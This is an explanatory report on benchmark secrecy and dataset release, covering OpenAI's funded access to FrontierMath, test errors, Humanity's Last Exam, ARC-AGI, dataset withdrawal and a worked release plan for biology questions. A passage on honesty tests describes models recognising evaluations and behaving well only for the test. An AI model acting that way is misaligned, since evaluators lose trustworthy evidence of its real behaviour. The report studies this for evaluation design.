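Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it under confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to email the problems or put them in online editors. Many people assumed that no AI company would see the problems.

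On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%, up from a previous best of 2%. Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its support. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* notes that OpenAI's involvement became public only when o3 set this record.

The following month, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems and owned them. OpenAI had all the problems and solutions except for a 50-problem holdout set, for which it would receive only the problem statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

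Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. But Epoch AI acknowledged that the agreement had not stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work. It had told only some of them.

The contributors had good reason to be annoyed. Some people involved in the dispute said that mathematicians had joined to help warn the world about dangerous progress, and might have refused if they had known a developer would get the problems. Epoch AI's staff apologised and said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems. One contributor replied that even a written promise wouldn't be very reassuring, because nobody could check whether OpenAI was keeping it.

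A promise not to train on the problems still lets a developer use them to guide its research. It can run the test on many small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. Rivals without access to the test can't do this. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3, and there had been little time to do so before the o3 announcement.

Epoch AI couldn't use the holdout set to check OpenAI's score in December, because the set wasn't finished. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the score but said the organisation couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. That test later gave a different result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several innocent explanations for the difference, including that OpenAI may have used more computing power or a different subset of the problems.

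### What the held-out problems revealed

Later results make it unlikely that access to the answers explains OpenAI's high scores. By 2026 the test had 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which range from undergraduate to early research level, and 48 research-level problems in Tier 4. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 28 of those in Tier 4. The table compares OpenAI's models' results on the problems with solutions it had and on the rest. The figures come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

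| Model | Tier | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (best of two runs) | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, OpenAI's models did better on the held-out problems, whose solutions OpenAI did not have. Training on the solutions would produce the opposite result, but the held-out problems may have been easier. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on the held-out part of Tiers 1 to 3, but Epoch AI found that neither this gap nor the model's gap on Tier 4 was statistically significant.

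This check is fairly weak, however. With only 53 held-out problems in the lower tiers, a gap of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also had the statements of those 53 problems, so it could in principle have worked out the answers.

Better evidence came in June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI had not given Anthropic the problems, so by then a developer clearly didn't need privileged access to do well. None of this settles how o3 got its 25%.

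### Faulty questions that outsiders couldn't see

Claude Fable 5 set that record on a corrected version of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed another 12. Until then, a model could solve a problem correctly and get no credit. Scores rose for all models on the new version, but the ranking stayed much the same.

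According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, OpenAI had noticed during its own testing that FrontierMath contained more errors than expected. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked them one by one. Other companies couldn't have found most of these errors because they could examine only the few public problems. OpenAI's special access meant it could learn which of its model's failures were real, while its rivals had to trust the scores.

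This is a strong argument for open tests, but publishing the questions might not have exposed the errors any sooner, because someone still has to check them and few people are paid to. SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit, about as long as the errors in FrontierMath lasted.

OpenAI next recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro, another coding test, but it retracted that recommendation too. This time the reason was broken tasks rather than contamination. OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

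Both later audits used AI models to find likely faults, which makes checking much less work. The owner of a secret test can now do this too, so secrecy is a weaker excuse for leaving errors in place. But with a public test, a company that scores badly can do its own audit, and readers can look at the disputed questions. Epoch AI can't show most of its corrections without revealing the secret problems.

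A time limit on secrecy would help. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k once three open models with different origins reached 95%, or in June 2025 if that came first. Keim had suggested a similar deadline for the secret toxin sequence. A deadline would also suit FrontierMath's Tier 4, which since September 2026 has not been much use for ranking the best models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, solving 40 of the 41 private problems, including the only one that no model had solved before. The best score in July 2025 was about 5%. However, OpenAI has rights over many of the problems, so Epoch AI may not be able to publish them all on its own.

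### Problems that nobody has solved

Another way to avoid leaked answers is to ask questions that nobody has answered yet. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 open problems from a public list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The questions can be public, and there is no answer key to leak or get wrong. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them.

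This test will still become contaminated as people publish solutions. Epoch AI (2026) lists 17 problems that people or AI systems have solved since the test began, and a future model could be trained on those solutions. For now, Epoch AI can check for this by comparing dates. As of 29 October, every model it had tested had training data that ended before the first solution appeared. The approach also works only where a computer can check the answer and there are plenty of unsolved problems, so it wouldn't work for a test of medical advice.

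### Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI

In 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published 2,500 questions and answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many academic subjects. They kept a private set of questions to detect models that had trained on the public ones. Epoch AI has been less open with FrontierMath, publishing only 12 of its 338 problems.

Every developer therefore has the same access to the published questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and outsiders can check the answers. FutureHouse, a research non-profit, did this within months and concluded that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. But anyone can also train on the questions, and an agent that searches the web during the test may find the answers. The private set can help detect training on the published questions, but it doesn't prevent that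 training or stop agents from finding the answers online.

ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzle tests, has more levels of access. Its second version has 1,000 public puzzles for training, 120 public ones for practice and two hidden sets of 120. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses one hidden set to test commercial models, which requires sending the puzzles to the developers' servers. It keeps the other for a contest in which entrants' programs run without internet access. If the first set leaks, the second should still be safe. This is a sensible compromise because researchers get plenty of material to study and the organisers don't have to trust every company equally.

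Hiding the puzzles doesn't by itself make scores comparable, though. On ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, the foundation recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard software and 99.9% with a different setup, according to EconoTimes (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, highlights the higher figure.

### Tests of honesty and misbehaviour

Publishing a test of honesty can spoil it even if nobody trains on the answers. Such a test might put a model in charge of an invented company's email and give it a chance to deceive its boss. Knowing that an arithmetic problem comes from a test doesn't help anyone solve it, but a model that recognises the email scenario can behave well just for the test. Its good score would then be weak evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

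Published scenarios, and the transcripts and arguments people post about them, give models plenty to learn from. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that Gemini 3 often mistook ordinary conversations for tests and could reproduce the BIG-bench canary string. These two behaviours may be unrelated, since the model could have become suspicious for other reasons, such as practising on many artificial tasks during training.

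The BrowseComp case is better evidence that models can recognise a test. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it might be taking one because the questions were oddly specific, so new questions in the same style would not have hidden the test. Evaluators testing honesty may need to change the whole setup as well as the details.

Always suspecting a test would keep a model well behaved only until it became confident that a situation was real, and until then its test results would be of little use. Some people think such a model would be safer because it might always behave.

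Keeping the scenarios secret also makes the results harder to check. Whether a model behaved dishonestly is often a matter of judgement, and outsiders who can't read the scenario can't tell whether the evaluator set an unfair trap. Evaluators could publish some examples with a canary string in every transcript, and ask people who write about them to include it. The string is most useful in those write-ups, because a search for the text of known questions, like Google's, would probably miss an essay that paraphrases a scenario.

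## What carries over to AI capability data and evaluation sets

The table compares the nine cases on four points: whether the creator could recall the data, whom the creator screened, who discovered problems, and what researchers lost because of the restrictions or withdrawal.

| Case | Could the creator recall copies? | Screening of users | Who discovered problems | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
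| MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC | No | None | An outside researcher and journalists | Students lost a standard benchmark, and critics lost an official copy to study |
| MegaFace and Diversity in Faces | No, despite records of who had applied | Applicants' own statements | A reporter, and photographers who sued | Some companies may now avoid data made for bias research |
| LAION-5B | No, but holders could clean their copies | None at first, then a form | Outside researchers | Eight months without an official version |
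| NIST face tests | Developers never had the hidden photographs | Developers' identity, but not their purpose | Academics using public documents and information requests | Outsiders can't study individual errors |
| UK Biobank | Partly | Researchers, institutions and projects | UK Biobank for the first GitHub copy, an anonymous emailer for the sale | More than seven months without the platform |
| Malware collections | No | From none to a sponsor in a permanent post | Nobody was well placed to notice misuse | Disabled malware won't run, and harmless files are often missing |
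| Pathogen data | Not after publication | No system existed in 2011 or 2013 | Nobody tracked how readers used the papers | Most laboratories waited 14 months for a toxin's sequence |
| WMDP and VCT | No, though contracts limit the use of VCT | None for WMDP, agreements for VCT | SecureBio's holdout set can reveal training on VCT | Outsiders can't check VCT's answers |
| FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam | No, though OpenAI promised not to train on FrontierMath | OpenAI got most of FrontierMath; anyone can get the public exam questions | Outsiders learned of OpenAI's access only after its record score | Errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems went uncorrected for over a year |

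Creators kept full control only of data that they never handed out.

### Copies, derivatives and late discoveries

Capability data and the models trained on them are as hard to recall as photographs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that once a model's weights are public, nobody can roll back every copy or ensure that every copy gets safety updates.

The original terms are also unlikely to carry over to derivatives. Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives of the three face and person datasets they studied, 21 of which made new applications possible. Derivatives of text are even easier to make, because anyone with a language model can reword a test question, translate it or write ten more like it. The results may have neither the licence nor the canary string.

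Outsiders discovered most of the problems in the earlier cases, but with capability data they may have little to find. The people who sold UK Biobank's records advertised them on a public marketplace, and the users of the Duke video published papers. Someone who trains a model at home on virus questions doesn't leave that kind of evidence.

The risks of a dataset can also change long after its release. In 2010 the best system scored only 84.5% on one of the Labeled Faces in the Wild tasks, so few companies had a commercial use for the dataset. Scores later reached 99.9%. Peng and colleagues found that 3 of the 38 results posted before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 posted after 2016. The website didn't warn against using the dataset to judge commercial systems until 2019, twelve years after release.

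Publishing questions about dangerous skills could become riskier in the same way, if later models learn more from a few thousand examples than current ones do. It could also become safer, if later models already know the answers. It's hard to tell in advance which will happen, so the creator needs to revisit the decision about whether to publish them.

Even a clear withdrawal notice may not reach the people who assemble training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers used to train language models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted. It estimates that 12,229 of them, roughly one in three, were in the collection. For 79% of a sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Journals have had formal retraction notices for decades, so withdrawn datasets probably fare no better.

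### Where the comparison fails

Lack of consent was the main complaint about the face datasets, but it hardly matters for exploit code. Few people would argue that malware writers should be able to opt out of SOREL-20M. Paying the people in a dataset or deleting their records on request therefore doesn't help much with capability data. Lawsuits like the ones in Illinois, where the photographers could show that their own pictures were in IBM's dataset, don't help much either.

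The people most at risk from capability data usually have no connection to the data. A licence between the creator and the user gives them little protection, and they can't find out they are at risk by searching the data for their names. The harm may also be rare but very large, which makes a good safety record weaker evidence that a release is safe. If a release created a 1% chance of disaster each year, there would still be about a 90% chance of ten years passing without one.

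Some capability data are easy to recreate, unlike a volunteer's medical history. A determined group could probably generate its own version of KaliBench's hacking commands. Virus measurements take much more money and expertise to produce, which is one reason Bloomfield and colleagues think controls on biological data could be so effective. Those controls would cause less delay if AI models learned to predict the measurements accurately, although somebody would still need a laboratory to check the predictions.

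Evaluation sets have a different weakness. They lose value when developers see them or models train on them. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) lists contamination, the presence of test examples in training data, among the technical reasons for withdrawing a dataset. It cites a study which found that C4, a large collection of web text, contained word-for-word copies of up to 14.4% of the test examples for various language tasks. Another study found that up to 10% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had duplicates in the training images. The same team published a corrected version, but many researchers kept using the original.

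### The case for restricting a narrow band of data

Bloomfield and colleagues want most biological data to stay open and would restrict only a small part of what laboratories produce in future. An advantage of their proposal is that creators can still publish restricted data later, whereas they can't reverse a decision to publish. Maiwald and colleagues' filtering experiments also suggest that a narrow restriction could work.

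One worry is that the restricted part will grow, because an official who approves a harmful release may lose their job, while hardly anyone notices the research that a refusal prevented. Precise rules would limit that growth, but nobody has written them for virus data yet. Until somebody does, local committees would have to make the kind of judgement that Bloomfield and colleagues criticise in the review of research on human subjects. Members of those review committees assess studies far outside their expertise.

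The approach also suits some fields better than others. WMDP's reviewers could pick out a small number of biology questions that seemed too sensitive to publish. Drawing such a line would be much harder in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw is the first step in both attacking a program and repairing it.

### Marginal risk as a test for release

The main argument for openness is that restricting data achieves little if people can already do the same harm without it. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues applied this reasoning to open AI models, arguing that their risks should be compared with those of closed models and existing technology such as web search. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way.

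OpenAI used this test for gpt-oss, the models whose weights it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company gave extra weight to added harm because it could do little after release. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three models that people could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It had trained its own model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks but tested the others without such training. If anything, this would have exaggerated how much gpt-oss added.

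Most developers are less thorough. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports the test but finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. It also warns that a comparison at release can't establish how much harm will follow, because other people may train the model further. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Arguments from marginal risk are only as reliable as the measurements behind them, and often nobody has made those measurements.

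Researchers can sometimes measure what a dataset adds by training the same model with and without it, as Maiwald and colleagues did with viral proteins. They can also give a model public documents instead and see whether it does just as well, as the KaliBench team did with manuals. These experiments can miss what a larger model would learn, but they are much better than arguing from how alarming the contents look.

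People still disagree about what to do when nobody has done the experiment. Requiring one for every dataset would be excessive, since most are harmless and their creators have little money. But if experts think a release could help someone cause mass casualties, it seems reasonable to wait a few months for a result, because the creator can't get the data back if releasing it turns out to be a mistake.

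### Reproducibility and the choice of gatekeeper

Restricting data also makes research harder to check. NeurIPS asks in its code of ethics that papers come with enough information for others to reproduce the results, and encourages access to code and model weights so that outsiders can audit them. A hidden test can partly meet this need if someone independent can rerun it and inspect the questions. FrontierMath's errors show what can happen when hardly anyone outside can do this.

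Whoever controls access can also favour some applicants over others. OpenAI had most of FrontierMath while its rivals had only a few sample problems, and the industry body that shares VCT mainly serves large developers. Bloomfield and colleagues report complaints from scientists that some NIH decisions on genetic data seemed arbitrary, or aimed at blocking research the agency disliked. Restricting the bird flu papers in 2012 would also have meant refusing details to countries that had supplied virus samples.

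The conditions NeurIPS (2026) set for its 2026 conference address part of this problem. Creators may restrict access to a dataset only when the public good requires it, for instance because the data are sensitive medical records. The application process must be open to a large section of the public, give quick answers and be guaranteed to last for many years. NeurIPS gives the example of PhysioNet, which shares medical data with anyone who has learned how to handle data on human subjects and agrees to its rules.

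A process like PhysioNet's is fair and probably prevents many careless mistakes. It would be much less useful for a collection of virus questions, because someone planning an attack could pass the required training course. Screening for bad intentions requires more discretion, which makes favouritism easier.

Bloomfield and colleagues propose deadlines, appeals and a public platform, which could limit favouritism fairly well within one country. They also want every country with significant biological research to adopt similar rules, partly because data cross borders easily. But a scientist whose government hasn't adopted such rules might have to ask a foreign committee for access, and it isn't clear why that committee would give the application much priority. An international body could hear appeals, though the experience of 2012 suggests it would be slow to set up.

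### Withdrawing a dataset properly

Luccioni and colleagues designed a procedure for withdrawing datasets so that they don't simply vanish. The creator would publish a report with six parts: the reasons for the withdrawal, a plan for carrying it out, a way to appeal, a timeline, rules for later access, and a check by conferences that new papers don't use the data. Each dataset would also have a permanent identifier, like the ones on journal articles, and a central registry would record its status.

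The framework illustrates its procedure with an invented dataset, FaceFeels, which contains six million faces that a laboratory collected from the web to train software to recognise emotions. The laboratory emails everyone who applied for the data and asks another website to remove its copy. Users have 30 days to appeal, and the laboratory answers within 15 days. It keeps one copy for approved researchers who want to audit systems trained on the faces. Keeping this copy addresses a complaint about disappearing datasets made by Crawford, who also helped create the framework.

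Parts of Luccioni and colleagues' framework would need to change for capability data. A month's notice before withdrawal could start a rush to download the data, so the creator should stop distribution first and explain afterwards. Detailed reasons could also show people which part of the data is most dangerous, the same problem LAION had with its list of links. The framework allows faster timelines and vaguer explanations when harm is likely, so it could probably accommodate both changes.

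Few creators seem to follow a set process for withdrawing a dataset, and *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found that there was still no standard one. Luccioni and colleagues cite a finding that only about 3% of computer vision datasets had permanent identifiers. Papers with Code, a website that listed machine learning datasets, put a prominent warning on its page for Tiny Images. But Coursera reports that the site shut down in July 2025, although its data are still available.

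Conferences have done more. NeurIPS keeps a list of withdrawn datasets and tells authors not to use them except to audit or criticise them. Its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) name DukeMTMC-ReID. *About Datasets*, a conference helpdesk page by Kellenberger, allows exceptions if a fair comparison is otherwise impossible, but says authors must justify them in detail. That would give students who need a withdrawn benchmark a way to ask for it. These rules don't apply to companies that never publish, and a reviewer may not realise that the MS1MV2 dataset came from MS-Celeb-1M.

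### Looking after a dataset that stays available

Peng and colleagues argue that datasets need stewardship, meaning that somebody should look after a dataset for as long as people use it. They separate responsibility from blame, because a person who didn't cause a problem may still be well placed to reduce it. Creators would watch for new kinds of misuse and update the terms. They could also require permission for any derivative outside categories approved in advance. Conferences would ask authors to justify their choice of dataset, and might review proposals for new ones before anyone collected the data.

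This is a lot to ask of creators, some of whom told Peng and colleagues that dataset work already earns little credit and that extra duties would put people off. Early review could save some effort, though, because it is much easier to redesign a dataset before paying people to make it.

Peng and colleagues deliberately leave out malicious users and people outside research, so their proposals suit evaluation sets better than capability data. A developer that might train on test questions by accident will probably welcome a canary string and clear terms, but neither will stop someone who wants the data for an attack.

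### What conference checklists achieve

NeurIPS also asks authors about misuse in the checklist they submit with each paper. According to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024), one question is about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "NA" and give a justification. The question makes them consider misuse before they publish, but it covers only whether the paper describes safeguards, so they can truthfully answer "Yes" even if the safeguards are weak.

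*A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 dataset papers from 2021 to 2023. About 40% mentioned ethical concerns. Only 20 of the papers set up a manual review of access requests, and 36 showed no licence. Many of the datasets were probably too harmless to need access reviews, but the missing licences are harder to defend because adding one takes almost no effort.

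Better evidence exists on how carefully people fill in a similar checklist at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) collected 73,922 answers from the conference's 2025 papers. In the main track, they judged 44.9% of the justifications for answering "No" to be poor or in bad faith, often because the justification was very short or empty. About 6% of the checklists contained contradictions. Some authors who said they had discussed risks pointed to a section that covered only technical limitations.

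Jinnath and Zhao also say that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. "Dismissed" may be a little harsh, since a paper on grammar might not have any risks worth discussing. But the empty justifications suggest that many people were just trying to finish the form.

NeurIPS has since tightened its dataset requirements. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that creators must describe limitations, likely biases and intended uses in a standard machine-readable file. The hosting rules (NeurIPS, 2026) also require the file to cover risks of misuse, name any source datasets and state whether the data are synthetic. This should make derivative datasets easier to trace when their creators declare the sources honestly. Software can check that the misuse field has been filled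 in, but a person still has to judge the answer.

The same rules require creators to make accepted datasets public by the deadline for the final paper. NeurIPS permits a private holdout set, but the public part has to be the paper's main contribution. The requirement helps reproducibility, but it also rewards teams for publishing data they might otherwise have withheld.

### A release decision for 5,000 laboratory questions

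Imagine that a university group has paid biologists to write 5,000 questions about why laboratory experiments fail, each with a detailed answer. The group wants to measure how well AI models can help in a laboratory, and other people want to train models on the set. Expert reviewers put 3,800 of the questions under general laboratory work, such as contaminated cell cultures, and 1,000 under virus methods that have both good and bad uses. They consider the remaining 200 clearly hazardous.

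Before deciding, the group measures how much a model could learn from the 1,000 virus questions. On its own computers, it trains an open-weight model on half of them and tests it on the other half, then deletes the trained model. Suppose the model scores 30% before training, 38% when it can consult public papers, and 50% after training. With 500 test questions, a change of two or three points could easily be chance, but the 12-point gap between public papers and training is too large for that. The virus questions are therefore capability data, and the group shouldn't publish them with their answers.

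| Part of the set | Questions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| General laboratory work, first half | 1,900 | Publish with answers |
| General laboratory work, second half | 1,900 | Host as a hidden test |
| Virus methods | 700 | Host as a hidden test, and show the answers only to inspectors |
| Virus methods, holdout set | 300 | Withhold unless the group needs to check for contamination |
| Clearly hazardous questions | 200 | Withhold |

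The published questions would help students, as well as companies building laboratory assistants, and would let anyone judge the quality of the group's work. Textbooks already cover most of the material, so the added risk is small. The group wants people to train on these questions, so it leaves out a canary string, which developers use to filter test data out of training sets. It gives the questions a permanent identifier and a licence that says what users may do with models trained on them.

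The other 1,900 general questions are no more dangerous than the published ones. The group hides them only because they would stop being a useful test if models trained on them. It splits the questions at random so that the two halves are equally difficult, but keeps near-copies of a question in the same half. Otherwise, a model could learn the answer to a hidden question from its published near-copy.

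The group runs open-weight models on its own machines. To test closed models, it has to send questions to the developer's servers, so it leaves out the answers and gets the developer to agree in writing not to keep or train on the questions. Developers can have their models tested up to four times a year and receive only overall scores, which makes it hard to work out the answers from the scores.

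The 300 holdout questions are there in case a developer breaks the agreement. If a model scores about 50%, it would have to score roughly seven percentage points higher on the 700 regular virus questions than on the holdout questions for the group to be fairly sure the gap wasn't chance. With 150 holdout questions and 850 regular ones, the gap would have to be about nine points. Sending the holdout questions to a closed model exposes them, so the group does this only when a score looks suspicious.

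The group keeps the 200 hazardous questions on a computer with no internet connection. It can still test open-weight models on them to see whether the other virus questions are a good proxy for them, as WMDP did with the questions it removed. If the reviewers think even one stored copy is too risky, the group should delete the hazardous questions, since the proxy check is useful but not essential.

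People outside the group also need to check the hidden answers, so the group invites government testers and several independent virologists to inspect them on a secure platform and publish the error rate they find. No AI company gets the answers, even if it helped pay for the project. Before the biologists start writing, the group tells them who is funding the work. It also publishes a list of everyone who has access.

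A vaccine laboratory may reasonably ask to train a model on the virus questions. The group could let the laboratory train and use the model on the secure platform, but shouldn't let it take the weights away, because the model may have memorised the answers. This will be too inconvenient for some laboratories, so a few useful projects may not happen. The group could reduce that loss by writing extra questions on the safest topics these laboratories need.

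The paper can present the 1,900 published questions as its main contribution and describe the hidden ones as a private test, which seems to fit NeurIPS's rules. It should also include the experts' scores, the marking method and a few invented virus questions as examples. Running the tests will cost money for years, so a small group might do better to hand the hidden set to a national testing institute.

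The group reviews these decisions every year. If a model that anyone can download beats the experts on the virus questions, most of the answers will effectively be public. The group can then repeat its training experiment with that model, ask experts to screen the questions again, and publish the ones that no longer add much.
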